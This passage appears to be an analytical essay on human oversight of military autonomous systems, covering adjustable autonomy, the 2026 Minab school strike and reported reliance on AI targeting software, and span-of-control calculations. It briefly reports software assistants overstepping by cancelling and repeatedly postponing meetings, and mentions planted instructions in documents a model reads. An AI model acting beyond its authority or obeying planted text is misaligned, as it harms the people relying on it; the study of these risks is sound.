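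Next, the planner turns "near the village" into a circle with a radius of one kilometre around a point on the map. The circle covers the houses but not the families who left them yesterday and are camping two kilometres up the road. The commander would want to include the camp if he set the limit to protect civilians, but he would want a long strip if he set it to keep the road open for his own trucks. The planner cannot choose between these shapes because nobody recorded the commander's reason for the limit.

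To divide the search among six scouts, a planner needs numbers. Suppose there is a 60% chance of a launcher in the northern valley and a 20% chance of one in the quarry, but a launcher in the quarry would be five times as likely to hit the bridge. A planner that only counts launchers found will search the valley first. One that weighs the danger to the bridge scores the quarry at 0.2 × 5 = 1.0 and the valley at 0.6, so it starts with the quarry. The second method follows from the commander's purpose, but not from the instruction "find every launcher."

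Finally, each scout receives an action. It must fly to certain coordinates at a certain height, photograph vehicles and report any that its software labels as launchers with at least 80% confidence. The instructions no longer mention the bridge, so if the scout passes over a line of civilian cars heading for the crossing, nothing prompts it to report them. Once jamming cuts the radio link, the scout has only these instructions, whereas a sergeant who lost contact could fall back on the commander's intent.

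The planner can restore some of what was lost by attaching contingencies to each task. The scout at the quarry might have orders to keep watching until 05:00 if it loses the link, because a launcher there could hit the bridge. It might also have orders to report any large group of vehicles on the road. These orders help only in situations the planner thought of. Giving the scout the written intent and a language model to interpret it would cover more situations, but less reliably, given how often models failed to draw inferences in the tests by Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues.

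An easier safeguard is for the planner to explain its plan back to the captain, as a subordinate would, because the captain is much more likely to notice a wrong circle on a map than a reason missing from an order.

### Plays and plain language

A play is a plan prepared in advance for people and machines, which an operator can call by name. The term comes from American football, where the quarterback calls a play and the other players know what to do. A captain might have a play called "valley search", with blanks for the area, the number of scout aircraft, the minimum height and the finishing time. She fills in the blanks, and the software works out the routes and what the remaining aircraft should do if one drops out.

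Testers can run a play thousands of times in simulation before anyone uses it. Because the captain knows the play, she can make a good guess at what her scouts are doing while the enemy is jamming her radio. But plays cover only situations their designers foresaw, and under pressure she may pick the closest play even when it fits badly.

Ordinary language covers far more than a set of prewritten plays, including requests such as "find somewhere the fuel trucks can turn round", for which no one is likely to have written a play. But it is ambiguous. A captain's order to "keep an eye on the eastern road" could mean one camera on the road at all times, a pass every 20 minutes, or an alert whenever somebody leaves the village. An experienced sergeant would know which the captain meant, or ask, but a language model may pick one meaning without mentioning the others.

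Designers can combine the two by having the language model translate the captain's sentence into a play and fill in the blanks. Her order comes back as "Road watch: scout 4, one pass every 20 minutes until 05:00, report vehicles", and she can see that this will miss people on foot. COA-GPT worked partly this way, since Goecks and Waytowich made the model choose from a list of permitted commands. The captain has to read the translation, so calling the play directly is quicker in an emergency.

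Limits on weapons should be enforced outside the language model, by simpler software that checks every command before it goes out. Otherwise the model could weaken the brigade commander's restriction on strikes near the village by misreading a sentence. An enemy could also weaken it by planting instructions in a document the model reads, such as an intercepted message.

### Agreeing on the situation

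Mica Endsley, an engineer and former chief scientist of the US Air Force, divides situation awareness into noticing what is there, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. Team members share situation awareness when they agree on these things, and they can agree on one without agreeing on the others. For example, the captain and the planner may both have a large vehicle at the quarry on their maps, but the planner treats it as a launcher, while the captain has just heard on the radio that an engineers' truck is parked there.

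The human and the machine don't have to share all their information. A person supervising several aircraft doesn't need to know each one's fuel level until one has to leave early. The human and the machine can also agree on a picture of the situation that is wrong, as the Patriot shootdown near Karbala showed.

A display can help by showing the assumptions behind a proposal. To choose which ones to show, the planner can rerun its calculation with each assumption changed and keep those that would alter its recommendation. For a strike on the quarry, the list might be:

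- The launcher has not moved since a scout photographed it 50 minutes ago.
- Friendly troops are more than a kilometre away, according to positions 12 minutes old.
- No civilians are present, according to a map from 2021.
- The image software works in fog, although nobody has tested it there.

At the rate of movement used earlier, there is about a 74% chance that the launcher is still in place. The captain would probably send a scout to take a new photograph, which would also give her some information about civilians.

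A display that lists the system's assumptions can include only what the system treats as uncertain. If a database labels a building "military" and the software accepts the label as fact, the display won't list it as an assumption. People also stop reading warnings when there are too many, so the display should require action on the most serious assumptions. For example, it could keep a building off the target list until someone has opened a recent image of it.

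### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. At least 156 civilians died, according to the UN findings summarised in Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM’s Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026). Most of the dead were children. Iranian state media put the toll at 168, according to an Associated Press story in The Korea Times, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026).

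The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. A Washington Post analysis of satellite images, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), dates its separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016. An outdoor play area appears on Google Earth as early as 2017, nine years before the strike. But Chennamkulath (2026) explains in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* that US intelligence databases still listed the site as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility.

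According to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times report, an American analyst flagged the change in 2019, but the note went unseen because the relevant computer systems did not exchange data. Chennamkulath similarly reports that some analysts had identified the changes but that the information never reached the main targeting database.

A further check should have caught the error. Intelligence officers are supposed to verify old targeting data from the Defense Intelligence Agency with material from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles satellite imagery, according to New York Times reporting reprinted in Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*. The same article says Iran's navy, to which the database assigned the site, had long been a low priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency. Schwartz's *Inquiry blames US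 for deadly strike on Iran school* reports that in March, investigators did not yet fully understand how the old data had reached Central Command or why nobody had verified it.

The US government has been slow to account for the strike. An official told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site had been hit (Frankel, *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago*, 2026). By 11 March a preliminary assessment had found the US at fault and a formal investigation had begun (OPB, *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school*, 2026). Egypt Independent reports that Central Command received the findings in April, but that officials then wanted to look further into failures going back years.

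In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress that the attack on the school in Iran "correlated" with a US strike. In June, President Trump said that "nobody did that on purpose" (Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*). Later that month he said he had seen nothing to make him believe the US was responsible. In July, members of Congress demanded the findings of the Pentagon's probe (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon still had not published them in late September.

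### The UN mission's findings

The UN Human Rights Council's fact-finding mission on Iran, a panel of independent experts, concluded in a report published on 17 September 2026 that the school building was "the intended point of impact". That finding rules out a stray missile or damage from a strike on the Revolutionary Guard compound next door. The mission also found that the building was clearly identifiable as a school and that the US had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target.

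An intended point of impact shows where someone aimed, but not whether they knew what the building was. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, opens by stating that the US intentionally targeted a school building, which is easy to misread as saying that the US knew it was a school. The passages he quotes refer to recklessness and to a failure "beyond mere negligence". The UN fact-finding mission concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, though Opinio Juris finds its legal analysis unconvincing and Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have made a stronger case.

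The mission used satellite images, photographs, video, outside expertise and 73 interviews, though the interviews also informed the parts of its report on Iran's own abuses. The US did not answer its requests for information. The mission therefore had good evidence of what the missiles hit and what the building looked like, but little access to decisions inside the American headquarters. It cited civil society organisations that thought the most likely cause was verification failures, including reliance on outdated intelligence. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had argued in March that using such intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

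### Officials' accounts of the Pentagon inquiry

Most public information about the decisions comes from officials who described the unpublished inquiry to reporters. Bloomberg published the most detailed account in September. According to Chennamkulath, who relays that account, the inquiry identified outdated intelligence, a wrong classification of the site, a compressed timeline for choosing targets and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. *Bloomberg* (2026), a summary in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, adds that satellite images had not been updated in time.

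Bloomberg's account also blames staffing cuts, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter. Congress created a Pentagon office in 2022 to prevent accidental attacks on civilians, but Defense Secretary Hegseth cut it back sharply. When the war began, Central Command had one person assigned to reducing civilian casualties, according to Schwartz, who cites NPR.

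PressTV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026) relays a CNN report that senior commanders bypassed warnings in a database that their intelligence on targets in Iran was out of date. PressTV is Iranian state media and has an obvious interest in the story. If the report is correct, the system did record the age of its data and people went ahead anyway, which makes the failure look less like a filing error. In that case, making the date more prominent would have achieved little, but a block that nobody could skip without opening a new image might have saved the school.

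Little is publicly known about later changes in procedure. At the end of August the Pentagon was exploring a partial restoration of its civilian protection programme, according to an NPR report that Lotz cites. It could also connect the analysts' system to the targeting database and make old records expire, but outsiders can't check whether it has done either while the inquiry remains unpublished.

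### The AI's part in the strike

The main system is the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that grew out of Project Maven. Anthropic's language model Claude was running inside it. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. The New York Times (2026) describes a smaller role, in which Claude worked with Maven and other software to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets. The two accounts could describe much the same process if a point of interest can become a target with one click, or very different processes if that step takes much human work.

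It is also unclear whether the software proposed the school. People may have put the building on a list long before the war. "Heavy reliance" on AI could mean that officers accepted Maven's suggestions without looking at the images, or that they used it to sort and schedule targets they had chosen themselves. System logs could settle much of this by showing when the school was added to the list, what the reviewers had on their screens and how long they spent reviewing it.

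Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* argues, based on unnamed sources, that the software was not at fault. Other evidence gives this view considerable support. The building's database record was wrong years before Claude existed, and a human planner using the same database could easily have chosen the same building. People also left the analyst's note where no one would see it and cut the staff who might have asked questions.

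Militaries made this kind of mistake before they had such software. In May 1999 an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. By the US government's account, officials had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency, but they got its location wrong and checked that location against databases that still listed the embassy at its old address. It was the only target the CIA had proposed in that campaign, so the volume of targets does not explain the error.

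The reply is that speed turned a bad record into a strike by removing the chance to catch it. Erfan writes that the AI was doing work that used to take analysts hours. If a careful check takes two hours, checking 1,000 targets would take 2,000 hours, which is a full day's work without a break for 84 analysts. If one record in 200 is wrong, the list would contain about five mistakes. Software that proposes 1,000 targets in a day does not reduce the time people need to find them. Semafor concedes part of this, noting that automation increases the possible number of strikes and could "make deadly errors at scale".

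How much weight the reply deserves depends largely on when the school became a target. If it had been on a list for years, there was plenty of time to examine the building, and the rush in February matters less than the earlier failure to examine it. If Maven first flagged it that day, the rush matters a great deal. The claim that AI was not to blame is still too strong, since the inquiry reportedly listed heavy reliance on AI among the causes. Erfan's headline, that the Pentagon "blames AI", is also misleading because it leaves out the other causes.

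Data and AI can both contribute to a targeting error, because a targeting system includes its records. If a commander buys faster software without paying to update the records, the system will produce errors faster. The same technology could have helped if it had been used to compare each target's classification with recent images. It might have flagged a playground inside a supposed naval base, though someone would still have needed the time and authority to act on the flag.

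Commanders can control the pace regardless of how the argument over Minab turns out. If 20 analysts are on duty at all hours and each check takes one analyst two hours, a headquarters can properly approve at most 240 targets a day, however many its software proposes.

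## How autonomy is raised and lowered during a mission

At midnight the captain has time to review most of the photographs from her scout aircraft and approve every move to a new search area. By 04:15 the engineers are about to reach the far bank and the enemy is jamming her radio, so she can't both review the photographs and approve every move. She has to give the aircraft more freedom than they had at midnight, and at 04:40 she may want to take some of it back.

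### Separate settings for separate functions

A single dial running from "manual" to "autonomous" would be a crude way to make such changes. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided a task into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Parasuraman and colleagues gave each function its own scale, from fully manual to fully automatic. The captain could set her aircraft like this:

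| Function | With a working link | After losing the link |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Scouts pick their own camera angles | The same |
| Analysing it | Software labels vehicles, and the captain checks the doubtful ones | Software labels vehicles and stores the images |
| Choosing an action | The captain picks from the planner's proposals | Each scout follows its standing instructions |
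| Carrying it out | Aircraft fly themselves but release weapons only on command | Aircraft fly themselves and release nothing |

Jamming gives the scouts more freedom to choose their next task, but it gives the armed aircraft no freedom to fire.

Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017), in *Humans and Autonomy*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, favour a similar division. They think that filtering information is a good candidate for automation, but that a person should usually oversee the choice of any action with serious consequences.

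The functions affect one another, however. Suppose the scouts photograph 400 vehicles and the software forwards the 12 it rates most likely to be launchers. The captain makes every choice, but she cannot choose a launcher that the software left among the other 388, so her control depends on how well it filters.

### Who changes the settings

With fixed autonomy, planners choose the settings before the mission and do not change them during it. This is the easiest arrangement to test and learn, but settings that suit the conditions at midnight will probably be wrong at 04:15.

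With adaptable autonomy, the person changes the settings during the mission, for instance by calling a pre-agreed play. The captain always knows what she has changed, but she has to make another decision when she already has too many.

With adaptive autonomy, software changes the autonomy settings when it detects a trigger. In the version Barnes and colleagues describe, the operator agrees before the mission which decisions will pass to the machine and when. This reduces her workload, but she may lose track of which settings are in force. Some systems let either the operator or the software change the settings, which researchers call mixed-initiative control.

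Workload is a common trigger for changing the level of autonomy, but software can't observe it directly. *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009) lists several substitutes, including the operator's performance, physical signs and a model that predicts when the operator will be busy. Such a model might assume that every captain is overloaded from 04:15 to 05:00, regardless of how the night is going.

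Model confidence is easier to use. The software handles the cases where confidence is high and passes the rest to a person. But this fails when the confidence figure is wrong, as when a model labels a snow-covered launcher a truck with 95% confidence.

A risk trigger sends a decision to the captain if a mistake would do serious harm, as in a strike close to houses. The trigger depends on records that show where the houses are. Risk and uncertainty should normally reduce the machine's authority, but in the Maathuis and Cools equation they increase it at the starting values.

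Lost communications are the easiest trigger to detect but the hardest to interpret. The captain may be silent because the enemy is jamming her, a hill is blocking the signal, or she is talking to someone else.

An adaptive system can respond to a trigger without transferring a decision. Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012) classify these systems by both what triggers them and how they change their behaviour. If a captain is overloaded, for example, holding back routine fuel reports for ten minutes might be enough.

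### Weighing a human decision against the wait

A machine that can either decide or ask a person needs a way to judge whether the answer is worth waiting for. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, treat this as a planning problem. Their model estimates how good the decision will be, given who makes it, and subtracts a penalty for the time spent waiting. It also requires the probability that the person will have replied by a given time.

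Suppose the planner has to decide where to send a scout, and it scores the mission's outcome from 0 to 1. The captain's judgement would add 0.2 to the expected score, and each second of delay costs 0.02 because the launcher may drive off. The gain from a reply after *t* seconds is:

0.2 − 0.02*t*

A reply after five seconds yields a gain of 0.1 over having the planner decide at once. After ten seconds the gain is zero, and after 15 seconds it becomes a loss of 0.1. When the captain's response time is known, the planner should ask her only if she will answer in less than ten seconds.

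A planner that asks a person for a decision usually doesn't know when she will reply. Suppose her replies take eight seconds on average, and the chance of one arriving in the next second is the same however long the planner has already waited. After ten seconds of silence, the expected further wait is still eight seconds. Waiting that long would lose 0.16 and could gain 0.2, so the planner should keep waiting. The ten seconds already lost don't affect this choice because the planner can't recover them. Scerri and colleagues show that whenever losses from delay grow at a constant rate and the chance of a reply stays constant, a machine that was right to ask should never take the decision back.

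Jamming changes this, because silence becomes evidence that no reply is coming. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the enemy has cut the link when the planner asks. After about six and a half seconds without a reply, that chance has risen to 20%. The probability of a reply in the next second is then about 0.8 × 1/8, or 0.1. The expected gain from waiting another second is therefore 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, equal to the loss from the delay, so from then on the planner should decide for itself.

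The planner can also reduce the harm from waiting. Having the scout circle behind a ridge, where it could still watch the only road out, might add a one-time penalty of 0.05 for fuel but reduce the penalty for delay to 0.005 a second. A 30-second wait would then be acceptable.

Someone has to set all these values before the mission, and they are mostly guesses. If the captain's judgement is really worth 0.4, a planner that stops waiting after ten seconds loses 0.38 each time she would have answered on the eleventh, because one more second would have subtracted 0.02 and added 0.4. Whoever chooses the numbers is deciding how often her judgement is used, so she and the brigade commander should see and approve them.

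Scerri and colleagues developed their model after a simpler rule failed. Around 2000, their software assistants rescheduled meetings and ordered lunches for a research group. At first, an assistant that asked its user a question waited indefinitely for a reply, even while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers changed the assistants to act without an answer after five minutes. One assistant then cancelled the group's weekly research meeting because its user had not replied in time. Another, applying a rule it had learned, postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.

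The replacement planned several steps ahead. It made thousands of decisions over several months, and the researchers described them as sensible. It also let users forbid particular actions outright. The brigade commander's limit on strikes near the village needs this protection, because no amount of lost time should outweigh it.

*Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests using similar rules to govern when today's AI agents act, ask for information, seek permission or return control. Such rules would have to account for whether an action is reversible. Most of the office assistants' errors could be undone, as could sending a scout to the wrong valley, but a missile strike could not.

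### Experiments with adaptive help

Parasuraman and colleagues (2009) tested a performance trigger on 16 adults aged 18 to 28. Each ran twelve simulated five-minute reconnaissance missions with one drone and one ground robot. Participants identified the drone's targets, restarted or rerouted the robot when it stopped, answered radio calls, and pressed a key when they noticed an icon move on the map.

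In some missions, participants did everything themselves. In others, software took over target identification at the halfway point, either regardless of the participant's performance or only if the participant had noticed fewer than two of the first four icon moves. Participants rated their workload for each whole mission, and all other results come from the second half of the missions.

| Measure | No aid | Fixed aid | Adaptive aid |
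|---|---|---|---|
| Icon moves noticed | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Questions about the situation answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload rating, out of 100 | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

The aid clearly helped. Adaptive aid had a statistically significant advantage over fixed aid for icon moves and workload, but not for the questions. Parasuraman and colleagues attribute this advantage to giving people help when they need it.

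Better timing can hardly explain the gap of 15 percentage points. Nearly everyone did badly enough to trigger the aid, so it came on in 60 of the 64 adaptive missions, at the same halfway point as in the fixed ones. People therefore got almost identical help in both conditions, and the results were the same when the researchers left out the participants who had not triggered it. The study is good evidence for automating part of an overloaded person's job, but it only weakly supports using that person's performance to decide when to do so.

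Another experiment, *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (2019), tested whether the operator, the software or both should switch a robot between manual control and self-driving. The operators also had a second task to work on. Performance on the main task was better when the software could switch, alone or along with the operator, than when only the operator could. When both could switch, there were 13.6 switches on average, and the software started only 1.3 of them. The software seems to have been most useful as a backstop for when a busy operator forgot to switch.

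Such software may also learn its users' habits. The robot controller in *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems* (2023) used the choices of earlier human operators to learn when to switch.

*Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) combined studies from 2000 to 2025 in settings relevant to industry. It found that adaptive automation reliably reduced workload and moderately improved performance and safety. People did better when they could see why the system had switched and could quickly override it. Badly timed or unexplained switches could reduce trust and narrow people's attention. None of the studies involved an enemy, so they are a better guide to how people cope with switching than to when a combat aircraft should switch.

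### What silence means

Designers have to choose what a machine does when its operator doesn't respond. Some missile defences act unless the operator stops them, which makes sense if waiting would mean being hit. Barnes and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the operator can override the system until a critical time limit, after which it engages the incoming missile automatically.

If an uncrewed vehicle lost communications, the Pentagon's 2012 directive (replaced in 2023) barred its semi-autonomous weapons from selecting and engaging any target that an authorised operator had not already selected. The rule did not require an aircraft to abandon a target that an operator had selected. The drones in Operation Spiderweb, which could carry on to their targets after losing the radio link, would arguably have satisfied it, since operators had chosen the target groups.

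A selection can become outdated, though. If the captain approves a strike on a launcher and the link then fails for an hour, there is a 30% chance that the launcher has moved, at the rate assumed earlier. A fuel truck or a family's van may be parked in its place. An approval that stays valid during jamming should therefore expire after a set time, perhaps a few minutes for a vehicle and much longer for a bridge.

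Flying and searching without a communications link are less contentious. According to *GURU* (2026), one mission commander in DARPA's CODE programme supervised several cooperating aircraft, including in trials without communications or satellite navigation. DARPA reported those trials in 2019, so the basic ability is several years old.

The US Air Force is testing uncrewed fighters, which it calls Collaborative Combat Aircraft, alongside crewed ones. In October 2026 it announced that the pilot of an F-22 had directed one in flight. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) compares the pilot to a quarterback giving high-level directives. In terms of the four functions, the pilot chose what the aircraft should do and left most of the details to it.

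The same type of aircraft fired its first air-to-air missile over the Mojave Desert in July (D'Urso, 2026, *YFQ-44A CCA Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM for the First Time*). A rival design has since fired one from its internal weapons bay at a digital target (Stassis, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*). A validation event will follow in December, according to DefenseScoop (2026, *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics*).

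A missile launch in secluded airspace is a necessary step that shows the aircraft can release a weapon, but it does not show how the aircraft would behave if an enemy jammed the pilot's link halfway through an engagement. Large exercises are a better opportunity to find out. *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick, 2026) describes plans to try the aircraft alongside crewed forces in an exercise called Emerald Flag.

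### Handing control back

A machine tends to return control when it runs into trouble, and by then the person may have stopped following what it was doing. *FleetScape* (2026) counts changes of control among the most mentally demanding events in supervising drone fleets. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) warns against turning active controllers into passive monitors, especially if others still hold them responsible for the result.

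In the waiting calculation, the captain's judgement was worth 0.2 as soon as she replied, which is only true if she has been watching the scout. If she has spent ten minutes on the radio to brigade headquarters, she may need 20 seconds to work out where the scout is and what it has seen. That delay would lose 0.4 and her judgement would gain only 0.2, so giving her the decision would make the outcome worse, even though she is the better judge. The planner would have to warn her before the decision became urgent.

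A machine's request for help can distract the operator from something important. In a preliminary experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues found that people noticed 35.2% of icon moves while they were working with the drone, but only 13.3% when the ground robot had stopped and its status bar was flashing. The captain could similarly miss a launcher starting to move across her map just as another aircraft prompts her for instructions.

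Alerts that an operator can notice without looking might help. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, found that touch alerts, with or without visual ones, improved people's awareness compared with visual alerts alone and did not add to their workload. They measured awareness with a rating scale, so the result may partly reflect how aware people felt.

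The wording of the alert matters too. In convoy simulations described by Barnes and colleagues, short text explanations reduced misuse of an AI assistant, while superfluous information did harm. An alert such as "Scout 4 lost the launcher behind the north ridge, 12 minutes of fuel, needs a new area" would probably be about right.

### Mode confusion and rapid switching

A mode error happens when someone gives an order that would be right in one mode while the machine is in another, as the tactical director did in Hawley's account of the second Patriot shootdown.

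Adaptive systems create more opportunities for this. An aircraft with four functions and only two settings for each has 16 possible combinations, and the captain has eight aircraft. She will do better with two or three named modes, such as "normal" and "link lost", that each set all four functions at once.

An aircraft can't report its mode during jamming, so the operator has to work it out. This is a reason not to use the most efficient switching rule. The planner's limit of six and a half seconds depends on an estimate of the chance of jamming, which the operator would have to guess. If the limit is always ten seconds, she can use a clock to tell which mode the aircraft is in.

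Rapid switching is a different problem, and the 2009 experiment shows how it could arise. Participants got the aid if they noticed fewer than 50% of the icon moves. They noticed an average of 57.8% with the aid and 22.6% without any aid. If the software had also withdrawn the aid from anyone who scored above 50%, a typical participant would have improved, lost the aid, got worse and then received it again. The aid, once on, stayed on until the mission ended, so this didn't happen, and the experiment did not test handing the task back.

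Chance would also cause some switches. Someone who notices 60% of moves on average has about an 18% chance of catching at most one of the first four, and she would then get help she didn't need.

Engineers usually deal with this by separating the two thresholds, as in a thermostat that turns the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 20. They can also set a minimum time between switches. For a human operator, the test for withdrawing help should use a different measure from the test for giving it. A good score with the aid doesn't show that she can manage without it, so a fall in the number of incoming tasks would be a better sign.

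### When the enemy chooses the mode

An enemy can deliberately cause most of the events that trigger a change in autonomy. If the aircraft return home when they lose the link, the enemy can make them leave by jamming it. If they switch to making their own decisions, the enemy can use jamming to cut them off from the captain, then show them a decoy that would not have fooled her.

If the planner takes over after six and a half seconds of silence, an enemy who can detect its requests only has to jam the link for seven seconds after each one. With one request a minute, the link would work 88% of the time, but the captain would still lose every decision to the planner, and she might blame a poor radio.

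An enemy can also manipulate triggers based on workload and confidence. Thirty plywood decoy launchers would keep the captain busy enough to trigger a transfer of authority to the planner, and well-made ones would also keep the software's confidence high. A trigger based on a critical event can reveal information to the enemy. Parasuraman and colleagues give the example of an aircraft that turns on all its defences when it detects the start of a certain kind of attack. An enemy could fake the start of such an attack and record how the defences respond.

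A sensible precaution is to let triggers that the enemy can imitate change how the aircraft fly and search, but never widen their permission to use weapons. The drawback at the river is that, while the jamming lasts, the two armed aircraft can strike only launchers that the captain approved in advance, and only if she has allowed those approvals to remain valid after the link is lost. If a new launcher drives out of the trees and aims at the bridge, the aircraft will film it but cannot strike it.

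## How many machines one person can command

Every decision the captain keeps for herself takes time, so her span of control, the number of machines she can direct adequately, depends on how much she lets them do alone. Eight aircraft would be far too many if she reviewed every choice they made, but she could direct many more if she reviewed almost none. Estimates of the limit from formulas, laboratory experiments and field trials range from one machine to more than 170.

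### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of robots one person can operate at once. Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* measures a robot's autonomy by its neglect time (NT), the time it can work unattended before its performance becomes unacceptable. Interaction time (IT) is how long a person then needs to restore acceptable performance.

Suppose a scout can search alone for five minutes and then needs one minute of the captain's attention. Its full cycle lasts six minutes and uses one minute of her time, so she can fit six scouts into each cycle. She attends to a different one every minute and gets back to the first just as its five minutes run out. In general:

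N = (NT + IT) / IT = NT/IT + 1

This is an upper limit because it assumes that the captain is busy every minute of the mission and that the scouts need her in strict rotation. Barnes and colleagues point out that neglect and interaction times are useful only if people can schedule their attention, which combat often prevents. The formula also assumes that the machines are identical and independent. At the river, losing one scout leaves more ground for the other five to cover, so they may all need new instructions at once.

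Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time a machine spends waiting for attention (WT):

N = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

If each scout waits one minute, the result is 5/2 + 1 = 3.5, or three whole scouts instead of six.

Cummings and Mitchell tested 12 people, nine of them serving or trainee officers. Each supervised four simulated aircraft attacking air defences, using one of four versions of the planning software. In the harder missions, accounting for waiting time lowered the estimate of how many aircraft one person could control by 36% to 67%, depending on the version. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough.

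Aircraft waited mainly because operators had not noticed a problem. Waits for this reason averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds when the operator was busy with another aircraft. One version of the software highlighted busy periods in advance and suggested schedule changes, but its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they missed other problems. Another version armed and fired weapons itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds, and even then the estimated number of aircraft one operator could control fell by 36%.

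The revised formula makes good sense for problems that nobody has noticed, since that time is lost, but less sense for queues. If a scout waits because the captain is helping another scout, the captain is already working, so adding the wait to IT counts the same minute twice. Waiting also grows with the number of aircraft, so a figure measured with four cannot be used to predict what happens with ten. Cummings and Mitchell offer the result as an upper limit, not as a prediction.

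### Reviewing decisions

A commander who must approve machines' decisions can estimate how many machines she can command from how many decisions each one raises and how long each review takes. Suppose each aircraft raises six decisions an hour, such as whether to follow a vehicle or change search areas, and she needs two minutes to review each decision. One aircraft takes up 12 minutes of every hour. If she can be busy at most 70% of the time, she has 42 minutes an hour for reviews, which is enough for three aircraft (42/12 = 3.5).

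Eight aircraft would need 96 minutes an hour. She has time for 21 of their 48 decisions, so the machines must settle at least 56% of them alone. If *a* is the share that the machines settle alone, her span is:

N = 42 / (12 × (1 − *a*))

At 90% the span is 35. Now suppose that 1% of the decisions she does not review are wrong.

| Share settled by the machines | Aircraft | Unreviewed decisions an hour | Unseen errors an hour |
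|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 56% | 8 | 27 | 0.27 |
| 90% | 35 | 189 | 1.9 |

The captain reviews 21 decisions an hour whether she has eight aircraft or 35. Once she has no time to review more, each extra aircraft adds six decisions an hour that nobody checks. Over a four-hour mission, the average number of unseen errors rises from about one with eight aircraft to between seven and eight with 35. Hepworth and colleagues also write, in general terms, that a higher ratio of robots to people gives the robots more freedom.

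The calculation assumes that all decisions take equally long to review and that the captain catches every mistake she looks at, which automation bias makes unlikely. It also assumes that the machines are as accurate on the decisions they keep as on those they pass to her. A good system would pass her the hard ones, which would reduce the unseen errors. But hard decisions take longer to review, and if they took four minutes each, her span at 90% would drop from 35 to 17.

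Finally, the calculation assumes that errors are independent. If they are, the chance of at least one unseen error in a given hour is 24% with eight aircraft (1 − 0.99^27) and 85% with 35. But if the aircraft share image software that fails in fog, they will make mistakes at the same time. The average for 35 aircraft could still be 1.9 unseen errors an hour, but a commander who planned for that average would be unprepared for one foggy night with dozens of errors after many clear nights with none.

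### Evidence for the 70% limit

Some research supports the limit of 70%. *Workload Modeling using Time Windows and Utilization* (Lee, Kolling and Lewis, 2011) summarises the main studies. In 1978 Schmidt used simulations of air traffic control to model how long tasks wait for a controller, and found that delays rose steeply as the controller went from 65% to 75% busy. Cummings and Guerlain found in 2007 that people redirecting cruise missiles did significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time, and a 2010 study of people controlling several drones found a similar effect.

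The steep rise in delays says little about human judgement, because any queue behaves this way. If decisions arrive at random and review times vary widely around their average, a standard formula gives the average wait:

wait = average review time × busy share / (1 − busy share)

With two-minute reviews, the captain's queue would look like this:

| Aircraft under full review | Captain's busy time | Average wait before review |
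|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 30 seconds |
| 2 | 40% | 1 minute 20 seconds |
| 3 | 60% | 3 minutes |
| 4 | 80% | 8 minutes |
| 5 | 100% | Grows throughout the mission |

It is less clear whether people also make more mistakes when they are busy more than 70% of the time. Lee and colleagues had 28 members of a university community set the speeds of simulated aircraft to avoid collisions, with breaks of different lengths. Errors rose steadily with the share of time people had been busy since the start of their last break. The fitted error rate was about 28% at one-third busy, 33% at 70% and 36% at 90%, with no jump in between. However, every work period ended at 90%, so nobody worked at a constant 70% long enough to show the effect.

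A commander would do better to base the limit on how long a decision can wait. If the average wait must stay under a minute because launchers drive off, the captain can be busy only a third of the time, so she can fully review only one aircraft. For routine changes of search area, where a ten-minute wait might be acceptable, she could manage four aircraft.

### Swarms at Fort Campbell

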